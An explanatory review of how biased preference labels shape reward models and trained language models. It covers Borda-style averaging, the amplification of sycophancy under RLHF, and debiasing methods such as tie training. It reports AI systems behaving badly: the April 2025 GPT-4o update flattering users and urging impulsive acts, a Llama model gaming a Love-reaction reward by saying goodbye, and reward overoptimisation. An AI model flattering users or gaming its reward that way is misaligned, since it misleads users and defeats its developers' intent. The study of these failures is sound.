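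The method could also miss the most harmful errors. If GPT-4o consistently favoured flattery, the reward model would learn to do the same and score flattering answers well above the alternatives. The method would then treat those labels as trustworthy and not flag them for human review. Xu and colleagues do ask for human feedback on a small sample of the most confident labels, fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, but this would probably catch only a gross misunderstanding of the task, not a subtle bias. The Skywork method has some protection because it starts from errors on human-verified pairs.

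### When one score has to represent everyone

Disagreement can come from something that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context. It could be an annotator's income or values, or the instructions the annotator was given, if a developer mixes labels for helpfulness and harmlessness without recording which is which. The reward model doesn't receive the hidden context as input, so the single score it gives each response has to average over it somehow.

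Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this average ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to each response's average win rate against the alternatives. The result holds when data are unlimited, every pair of responses is equally common, and the model can give each response any score.

For example, suppose 100 judges compare three responses. Of these, 51 rank them A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A.

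| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

A beats each rival head to head, but B has the highest average win rate and so gets the highest score. The fitted Bradley–Terry model puts B's score 0.71 above A's, which predicts that B would beat A 67% of the time, although B would narrowly lose. At β = 0.1, a policy that initially produced A and B equally often would come to produce B about 1,200 times as often as A.

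B may still be a reasonable choice, since every judge ranks it first or second, while 49 of them rank A last. A believer in majority rule would pick A, but someone looking for a compromise might pick B. But a developer who uses the standard loss adopts the Borda rule without having considered this choice.

Now suppose the developer never asks the judges to compare B with C. A then scores highest, with B and C tied 0.04 below it, even though all 100 judges prefer B to C. If the other two comparisons are equally common, B returns to the top once just over 1% of the data compares B with C. The judges and their opinions stay the same, so the choice of which pairs to show them can determine whose favourite wins.

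Borda counting also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If 48 of the 51 judges who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 50.5% and A would win. Paid annotators would struggle to coordinate this because they rarely know how others are voting, but an organised group might manage it on a public voting site.

A slight preference among the majority can also outweigh a strong need among the minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises applicants to American colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 unit to 80% of users and 20 units to the low-income students who make up the rest. Its average value is 3.2 units, but users prefer answers that include it in only 20% of comparisons. If it were worth only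 2 units to low-income students, the average would be −0.4 but the labels would be the same, so no method could tell the two cases apart from these choices alone.

Hidden context can distort the ranking when it affects some responses more than others. If it adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response, as ordinary lapses of judgement might, the ranking generally still matches the average benefit.

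### Recording who judged

Recording which annotator made each choice, as Community Alignment does, lets a developer see whether disagreements follow a pattern. In the three-response example, the developer would find two groups with consistent but different rankings, instead of 100 people who seem uncertain about A and B.

Annotator IDs can make people easier to trace, and they help little unless each person judges many pairs. They also don't capture changes within a person, such as fatigue. Even with a perfect record of who prefers what, the developer still has to decide which response the model should give.

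### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that needs no record of the annotators. Their reward model gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number. One version predicts an average μ and a spread σ, and takes the chance that response a beats response b to be

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the response.

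To test this, they used the separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF. The text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness labels and 77% when it learned from the harmlessness labels. The figure fell to 53% when the two sets were mixed, so the method detected the conflict without information about its source.

They then checked how often each reward model preferred an unsafe response when the prompt was a jailbreak, which is designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The last two rows use a second version of the method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores.

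| Reward model and labels | Prefers the unsafe response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the lowest 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking responses by the low end of their score range, which penalises a response that does well on one criterion and badly on the other. Learning the range did not help by itself.

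The same caution could do harm with information about Pell Grants, which divides users. Ranking by the low end would count against it even more than the ordinary score does. The method also doesn't distinguish between a wide spread caused by conflicting values and one caused by a response that is hard to judge. Conflicting values might call for a political decision, while a response that is hard to judge might call for better-informed annotators. If developers know which criterion annotators used for each label, they can train a separate reward model for each criterion and choose openly how to combine them.

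### Weighting groups

Another option is to give some groups' judgements more weight. Coyne discusses "jury learning", a 2022 proposal by Gordon and colleagues to model every annotator and let the developer choose which people or groups determine the result, and in what proportions. In the Pell Grant example, each low-income student's choice would need to count more than four times as much as each high-income student's for the information to win most of the weighted vote.

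Explicit weights make the decision visible, but someone still has to choose them and define the groups. Members of a group may disagree with each other as much as with outsiders, and giving a small sample a large weight magnifies its errors. If the annotators have authority because they represent the public, the developer needs a reason the public could accept for departing from equal votes. But Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept losing a majority vote if they can expect to win others, and a minority with consistently different preferences may never win.

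Ramesh and colleagues (2024) avoid fixed weights by giving priority to whichever group currently has the highest loss. This protects a group whose preferences would be lost in an average. But a group's loss can be high because its members choose inconsistently, and then the extra weight mostly makes the model fit noise.

### Personalising

If people want different things, a model could give them different answers. For example, it could mention Pell Grants to low-income students and omit them for everyone else, which would be impossible with a single ranking for all users. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe a 2024 method by Poddar and colleagues that infers a hidden variable for each user and trains the reward model to use it. The method outperformed existing approaches by 10% to 25% when users' preferences differed.

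However, the model has to learn enough about each user to do this. A student who never mentions money might miss the information that matters most, and inferring income from someone's writing raises privacy concerns. Asking the user is safer when practical.

AI judges may also represent users with unusual preferences poorly. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) gave Qwen3 models explicit criteria for choosing between responses. The models could follow criteria that matched or opposed the crowd's usual preference, but they were consistently less accurate when the criteria opposed it. If a developer used such judges to label data for a minority, the labels would be skewed towards the majority's preferences.

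Personalising formatting, as in the experiment on Community Alignment, carries little risk, but personalising political answers could reinforce each user's existing beliefs. On questions of fact, letting users' preferences set the standard would reward the model for repeating their mistakes.

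## How does a bias in the labels change the trained model's behaviour?

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and says they think it can. A language model will sometimes agree and sometimes explain that it can't. Agreeing would be sycophancy, which here means endorsing a user's stated or implied view when it is wrong. If annotators slightly favour the answers that agree, the trained model may agree far more often than it did before training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens.

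### From the reward to the behaviour

As before, the optimised policy π reweights the starting model π₀ by exp(r/β). (Shapira and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.) Let g be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The change in how often the model agrees is then

E_π[g] − E_π₀[g] = Cov_π₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

Because Z(x) is always positive, optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour covaries positively with the exponentiated reward among the starting model's own responses. This holds for any behaviour, not just sycophancy.

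The formula is simpler for a behaviour that is either present or absent. If m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by m₁/m₀.

When optimisation is weak (large β), the change in how often the model agrees with the user depends only on the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses. As β shrinks, the change depends increasingly on the highest-scoring responses of each kind, and its direction can reverse. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are excellent and score 3. A model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time would agree 37% of the time at β = 1, but only 13% at β = 0.5.

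### From the labels to the reward

A mixed pair contains one agreeing response and one correcting response. If P is the chance that annotators pick the agreeing one, the mixed-pair statistic is

B(x) = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

Shapira and colleagues proved that if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, B equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. Comparing two agreeing responses can show which is better written, but not whether agreeing is better than correcting.

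If annotators pick the agreeing answer in 60% of mixed pairs, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With constant reward within each group, the optimised policy agrees this often:

| β | Starting model agrees 30% of the time | Starting model agrees 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 37% |

The figures are the same if the rewards vary within each group, provided they vary equally in both and the agreeing group's scores are shifted up by 0.41. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly disappears when the starting model is confident enough that it almost never agrees. But the last column shows that a starting rate of 1% offers little protection under strong optimisation.

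A reward model can score agreeing responses lower on average than corrections even when labelers prefer agreement in most comparisons. The difference in average score is an average of log-odds, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat any correction 60% of the time, while the tenth endorses something dangerous and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of their comparisons with corrections but score 0.09 lower on average.

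That exception offers developers little reassurance, because in this example agreement falls only when optimisation is weak (β above about 10). With stronger optimisation, the policy drops the dangerous responses and produces more of the other agreeing responses, so agreement rises to 37% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1.

Bias in the labels also predicts bias in the reward less reliably when annotators' choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four responses in which B is 0.32 but the fitted gap is −0.07. They also proved that the gap must be positive if B is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. This condition is demanding because, if all the win rates lie between 10% and 90%, a 60% preference for agreement guarantees a positive gap only when the predicted win rates are off by less than about 3.6 percentage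 points on average.

### How large the bias is in real labels

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper by Meta researchers, roughly estimates how much preference labels favour agreeing with the user. An AI judge graded how far each response went along with the user's claims. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The figures were 28.4% and 19.8% for Chatbot Arena, and 15.8% and 14.3% for Community Alignment. The remaining comparisons in each dataset were ties.

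Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, almost the same as in the worked example, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The paper calls this preference weak, but at β = 0.1 even the Community Alignment preference would raise agreement from 30% to 54%.

These win rates cover valid claims as well as false ones, and agreeing with a valid claim is usually right. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while the less agreeable response led by 2.3 in Community Alignment. A reward model that could recognise false claims might learn a different preference for agreement on those claims, but one that couldn't might learn from the valid claims that agreement is good in general.

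### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The questions came mostly from factual benchmarks. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 agreeing responses and 64 correcting ones, and compared the two sets' average reward scores.

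Responses that agreed with the user received a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so corrections scored higher on most prompts. The rate of higher-scoring agreement was similar for all three reward models and rose slightly when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers next tested best-of-N selection, which samples N responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Write U for a response's reward quantile, meaning the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. The change in behaviour is

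E_N[g] − E_π₀[g] = N · Cov_π₀(g, U^(N−1))

Best-of-n selection depends only on how responses rank, so even a tiny gap between the average scores of agreeing responses and corrections can have a large effect if scores vary little within each group. If every agreeing response outscores every correction, best-of-2 selection raises a model's agreement rate from 30% to 51%, and best-of-4 raises it to 76%. If instead the average gap is 0.41 and scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-2 raises it only to 35%.

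As predicted, a larger N led to more sycophantic answers among the selected responses on prompts with a positive gap, and fewer on prompts with a negative gap. Since the formula is exact, the useful finding is that a gap measured on one model's instructed responses also held for another model's ordinary ones. A public checkpoint trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting model, but the researchers did not train it against the reward models they had measured.

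The 30–40% figure has weaknesses. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, and the agreeing ones may have sounded warmer or more confident. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. Agreement also isn't sycophantic in one of their prompt templates, where the user suggests the correct answer, or in an example prompt that asks for the model's favourite colour.

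### A penalty for agreement

If developers can't remove the bias from the labels, they could correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy closest to the ordinary optimised one, in KL divergence, that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does. They proved that ordinary training produces this policy if the reward for agreeing with a false belief is lowered by

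λ(x) = max(0, β ln(m₁/m₀))

In the worked example, λ is 0.41 at every β, which exactly cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 30%. The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what was already there.

Calculating λ separately for each prompt would take too much computation at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement at its starting level. This penalty could be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. Both versions need a detector for agreement, including implied agreement, and a way to tell when the user is wrong. The policy could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, and penalties can also have unintended effects on answers that rightly agree. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, though they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score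 made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

### Do people label their own prompts differently?

Annotators might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. The second reason should matter most when annotators judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that labels from prompt writers produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than labels from independent annotators.

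None of these studies tested whether people favour agreement with false claims more when they judge answers to their own prompts. Existing datasets can't answer this because they differ in too many other ways. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts and often favour agreement with invalid claims, which fits the conjecture. Community Alignment's annotators also wrote many of their own prompts, but showed almost no such preference. Their candidate responses, however, came mostly from one model asked to express diverse values, and about 70% of pairs were tied on agreeableness. A fair test would have both the people who wrote the prompts and other people label the same pairs of responses, then compare their labels on false claims.

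### How much sycophancy comes from preference training

Optimisation can amplify sycophancy only if the starting model already produces some. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open model families after each stage of training. The table shows the scores, in percent, before and after preference training with DPO or a related method. The scores before it are for the starting model, which has learned to imitate example responses through supervised fine-tuning.

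| Model | Abandons a correct answer under pressure | Echoes the user's opinion | Protects the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The average change across all nine was 0.3 points. A later training stage that used checkable rewards raised OLMo's opinion score by another 11.7 points, more than preference training did in any of the nine cases.

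Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. They also looked for an internal direction associated with sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Fine-tuning datasets activated it about as strongly on average as preference datasets in two of the three model families, and there was much more fine-tuning data. This evidence is only suggestive, because data that activates a direction doesn't necessarily strengthen it.

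These results are compatible with the covariance formula, which allows changes in either direction, and with the finding that average rewards favoured correction on most prompts. But they are weak evidence about reinforcement learning from human labels. The Tülu recipe, for example, uses GPT-4o's judgements and trains directly on fixed pairs. Fine-tuning examples written by other models could also pass on habits from those models' preference training.

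A training experiment in *From Preference Data to Personalization* found a modest effect. The researchers chose 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

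### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

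The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The formulas show how that could happen, because gaps add when rewards do. If the main signal favoured correction by 0.3 and the new one favoured agreement by 0.5, the sum would favour agreement by 0.2. At β = 0.1, that would make the odds of agreeing about seven times as high as in the starting model. (These gaps are only illustrative.)

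OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the launch. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though testers had not been asked to look for sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they share much of the bias in the new reward. OpenAI launched the update based on those results and later called this the wrong decision.

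After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and would let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and offer some users early access. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

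OpenAI's account is credible but doesn't isolate the cause. The company described its assessment as early and said that changes to feedback, memory and training data may each have contributed. Memory can increase inappropriate agreement without any change to the reward. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, placing a matching user profile directly before the query raised such agreement by 7 points across 14 models.

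### Goodbyes and goblins

Meta traced a behaviour to its labels more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It trained a reward model to predict which Meta AI responses users would give a heart, called a Love reaction. Users gave one to only about 0.1% of messages, often as a friendly way to end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

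The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the weight on this reward, and tested them on real users:

| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

A goodbye was probably a sign that a conversation had gone well, rather than the reason users liked it, but the model learned to say goodbye anyway. With the highest weight, it sometimes did so turn after turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both versions trained with the Love reward also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Response length hardly changed, because the researchers had made sure the reward was only weakly related to length.

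This is stronger evidence than the GPT-4o episode, because the researchers found the pattern in the labels and then saw it grow as the weight on the reward increased. User reactions alone would have made the most heavily optimised version look best.

A rewarded habit can persist after developers remove the reward, as the goblins in ChatGPT's responses show. OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even without the personality. OpenAI found many examples containing creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It attributes the habit to a loop in which a model produces the rewarded words, developers reuse its responses as fine-tuning examples, and the next model starts out with the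 habit. Sycophancy could spread in the same way. Someone testing each training stage would then attribute it to fine-tuning, even though a preference reward had started it.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Reward overoptimisation happens when a policy's reward keeps rising while the quality developers want gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this using a large "gold" reward model instead of collecting huge numbers of human labels. It trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

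Gold reward typically rose and then fell. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, gives a formula for best-of-N selection that amounts to

gain in gold reward = a√K − bK

K is the KL divergence from the starting model, while a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at K = (a/2b)² and returns to zero at four times that value. In the 2022 experiments, larger policies also gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount.

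According to the same review, DPO shows the same pattern even without a separate reward model, sometimes before it has finished one pass over the data. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a comparison in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one under DPO and similar methods.

The early work did not find a clear rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the gain from M comparisons is at most

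s √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons can support a K of up to about 6.4, roughly the distance reached by picking the best of 1,600 responses. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the supported K only to 8.7. Going beyond the supported K can't raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation.

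Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold reward grew very slowly with more data, as predicted. For the smallest reward model, however, √(ln M) fitted barely better than ln M, explaining 99.2% of the variation compared with 99.0%. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

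The slow growth persisted when the researchers randomly changed about a third of the labels. But these experiments can't show the effect of systematic bias, because the gold model both labels the data and scores the results, so any bias it has counts as quality. A test that relies on the annotators who supplied the labels would also miss their shared biases.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that true quality can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, instead of rising and then falling. The excellent corrections in the earlier example produce the last of these three patterns, because agreement first rises and then falls. If the reward gap in favour of agreement is constant, answers to users with false beliefs get worse from the first step of optimisation. Average quality may still rise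 if most users have no false belief to endorse, so a developer would need to test prompts with false beliefs separately to notice the decline.

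## How can comparisons be designed so that the intended quality is learned?

A team that is still collecting comparisons can keep much of the bias out of the reward, rather than only limiting how hard it optimises a biased one. Quality and length tend to rise together in ordinary preference data. Experimenters in other fields separate such factors with a factorial design, varying each one independently and testing every combination.

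### Four answers to one question

To study length, a team could write four answers to each prompt. For the question about the South African president, they might be:

| | Shorter | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Cyril Ramaphosa. | The person who currently holds the office of president in South Africa is Cyril Ramaphosa. |
| Worse | Jacob Zuma. | The person who currently holds the office of president in South Africa is Jacob Zuma. |

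These answers make six pairs. Two pairs differ only in length, two only in correctness, and two in both. The correct answer is longer in one of those last two pairs and shorter in the other. If the team collects the same number of comparisons for each pair, correctness and length are uncorrelated across the dataset, so the weight learned for one does not include the effect of the other.

Suppose annotators choose as if correctness were worth 0.8 and the extra words 0.4. The long correct answer then beats the short wrong one 77% of the time, because the score gap is 1.2. The short correct answer beats the long wrong one only 60% of the time, because the gap is 0.4. The first gap is the sum of the two weights and the second is their difference, so the two comparisons together determine both weights. The first comparison alone is not enough, because weights of 1.2 and 0 would also produce 77%.

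The pairs that differ only in length can also show whether the effect of length depends on correctness. Padding might annoy readers of a correct answer but make a wrong one sound more authoritative. A single weight for length would average the two effects.

If the longer answer wins about half the time, the margin of error for its win rate at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of matched pairs. Estimating the win rate to within 5 points therefore takes 385 pairs, assuming the judgements are independent. Five annotators judging the same 77 pairs would also produce 385 labels, but if their judgements of each pair had a correlation of 0.2, the margin would grow to 6.7 points, so it is better to spread the labels over more prompts. Checking for an interaction takes more data, because estimating the difference between two win rates to within 5 points requires 769 pairs for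 each.

A margin of error of five percentage points may be too coarse. A 55% win rate for the longer version corresponds to a score gap of 0.2, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of that version by about seven. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 9,600 pairs.

A balanced design measures annotators' preference for length but doesn't remove it from the labels. A developer who doesn't want to reward length needs some labels that don't depend on the annotators' taste.

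### Ties with random labels

Moya and colleagues propose a method called tie training to supply such labels. A tie is a pair of responses that are equal in the intended quality but differ in a spurious feature, such as the two correct answers above. The developer tosses a coin to decide which response in each tie counts as preferred, adds the ties to the ordinary pairs, and trains with the usual loss.

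Labelling ties by coin toss penalises any difference between the two scores. If the model scores one response 1.0 higher, its loss is 0.31 when that response wins the toss and 1.31 when it loses, an average of 0.81. If the scores are equal, the loss is always 0.69. Training on many such ties therefore pulls the gap towards zero, where the pull stops. The repair in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had no such stopping point, because it added pairs in which the feature always lost.

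In the earlier equation for the learned weights, Σθ = (2/β)μ, ties add nothing to the winners' average lead μ because the coin favours neither response. They add to Σ, but only for the spurious features. If a fraction α of the training pairs are ordinary and the rest are ties, the solution becomes

θ = (2α/β) Σ_mix⁻¹ μ, where Σ_mix = αΣ + (1 − α)Σ_tie

Write k for the variance of the spurious differences in ties divided by their variance in ordinary pairs. If the spurious features all vary equally and independently of each other, the size of the spurious weights falls to at most this fraction of what it was:

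**α / (α + (1 − α)k)**

With 75% ordinary pairs and k = 5, the bound is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25), or 37.5%. A variance ratio of 5 means that the difference in length between responses is typically 2.2 times as large in a tie as in an ordinary pair.

The actual reduction can be larger. In the earlier example, quality and length had a correlation of 0.5 and the model learned weights of 0.8 and 0.4. Adding these ties would lower the weight on length to 0.12, 31% of its former value. The weight on quality would rise to 0.94, because longer answers still tend to win and quality now accounts for more of their lead. With a policy optimised at β = 0.1, one extra unit of length would multiply an answer's odds by 3.5 instead of 55.

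More ties would shrink the weight further, but never to zero. At the same variance ratio, ties would have to make up 64% of the data to lower the bound to 10%. The bound relies on the approximation for small score gaps, so it is only a guide for a large network.

To test the method on a language model, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and star rating helped determine which hotel was better. In the training data, better hotels also had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more staff, though these features did not make a hotel better. They then trained a second model on data that was 30% ties. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal value, one with the most attractive spurious features and the other with the least attractive.

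| Correlation between true value and spurious features at test time | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92% | 92% |
| Removed | 74% | 83% |
| Reversed | 64% | 87% |

The choice of ties affected accuracy under the reversed correlation, which reached only 77% when the slightly better hotel in each tie also had the more attractive spurious features. Adding more ties helped less after the first few hundred. In a separate set of runs, making ties 10% of the data produced about half the improvement that making them 50% did.

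Puzzlingly, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. If it still relied a little on the spurious features, it should have done worse. The test sets may therefore have differed in some other way.

### Picking the ties that teach most

If a model already gives both responses in a tie the same score, training on that tie changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up from October 2026, uses this fact to get more benefit from fewer ties. The developer first trains a model on the ordinary pairs alone, then uses it to score a pool of candidate ties. The developer then adds the ties with the largest score gaps, in either direction, to the training data with random labels and trains a new model from the original starting point.

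For log-linear policies, the paper proves that this rule gives the largest expected reduction in spurious reliance among rules that use only the score gaps. The proof covers small additions of ties and assumes that the ties' spurious differences are normally distributed. A rule that also uses gradients, and needs more computation, performed about as well on the hotel task and worse on the paper's other language task.

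That other task used real response pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, in which the safe response was always preferred. The researchers inserted blue-diamond emojis into the responses, usually more of them into the safe one. Each tie contained the same safe response with and without its emojis. For both tasks, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 ordinary pairs plus ties from a pool of 2,000, and tested it with the correlation reversed:

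| Task | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties were more effective than 750 random ones. Without ties, accuracy was 30.5%, which isn't comparable to the 64% in the earlier hotel experiment because the task was constructed differently. The 500 selected ties also raised accuracy from 73.4% to 92.9% when the spurious features carried no information, so the model hadn't simply learned to prefer old buildings and small lobbies.

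Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy where the shortcut still works. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy on emoji pairs like those in training fell from 96.1% to 92.6%. Selected ties also worked better than random ones in a single run with Qwen3-4B, a larger model from another family. Accuracy on hotels was 62.6% with 500 selected ties, compared with 27.2% with random ones.

When there were many ties, retraining from scratch worked better than continuing to train the biased model. With the full pool, retraining reached 95.3% on hotels, compared with 80.2% for continued training.

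### Rewriting, borrowing and reversing pairs

Other methods need fewer hand-built ties or use labels that favour a particular answer. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite responses from 50,000 pairs in which the longer response had won. One type of rewrite kept the meaning but matched the length of the competing response, while the other kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details.

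The researchers classed a reward model's choice between two responses as length-biased if matching the responses' lengths reversed that choice in more than half of the comparisons for the pair. They classed 47% of pairs this way, then trained reward models on the reversed choices and on pairs in which an original response was preferred to a degraded version of the same length.

The effect on the reward model is hard to interpret. When people had preferred a much shorter answer, the original model also scored that answer higher 25% of the time, and the retrained model did so 49% of the time. Retraining may only have removed the preference for longer answers, because the model scored about 50% on RewardBench both before and after, no better than guessing. The policy results are stronger evidence. The policy trained with the retrained reward model had a length-corrected win rate of 37% against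 Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval, compared with 19% for the policy trained with the original, and its answers were 45% shorter.

RRM, another method from 2025, makes ties without rewriting anything. As *Selective Tie Learning* describes it, RRM takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current prompt. Neither response answers the current prompt, so neither should score higher for its length or formatting. The developer doesn't have to name a spurious feature. But because the two responses also differ in content, the theory of tie training doesn't cover these ties, and they can shift the weights on intended features.

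Some datasets contain unidentified ties. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) tried to make a model recall recently learned facts more accurately, using preference pairs that favoured a reference answer over the model's own. For questions about a set of stories, however, an AI judge rated the model's answer factually correct in about two thirds of pairs, so those pairs differed only in style. On those pairs, ordinary DPO would teach the model to avoid its own correct answers.

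They reversed the labels on the pairs without a factual difference, instead of randomising them, and gave each of these pairs a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of all pairs that have a factual difference. With p = 1/3, the weight is 0.5. For every pair that pushes the model towards the reference style, two others push it away half as hard, so the effects of style cancel at the start of training.

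| Test | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Reversed ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (questions about stories) | 56.2% | 56.5% | 59.2% |
| AToKE (facts that change over time) | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |

The QuALITY figures come from each method's best checkpoint, and three runs with reversed ties averaged 58.6%. The AToKE figures come from one run per method, although two other base models showed the same pattern. Reversal is exact only if style differs in the same way in every pair. Random labels don't need that assumption, but they reduce the weight on style without cancelling its source. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not test random labels on their data.

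### Asking annotators for their reasons

Annotators could also state which feature determined their choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated robots with a method called ReCouPLe. A language model converts a reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the space where the reward model represents the robot's behaviour. Training makes the part of the representation along that direction explain the choice. A stricter version also pushes the rest of the representation to contribute equally to the scores of the two behaviours being compared.

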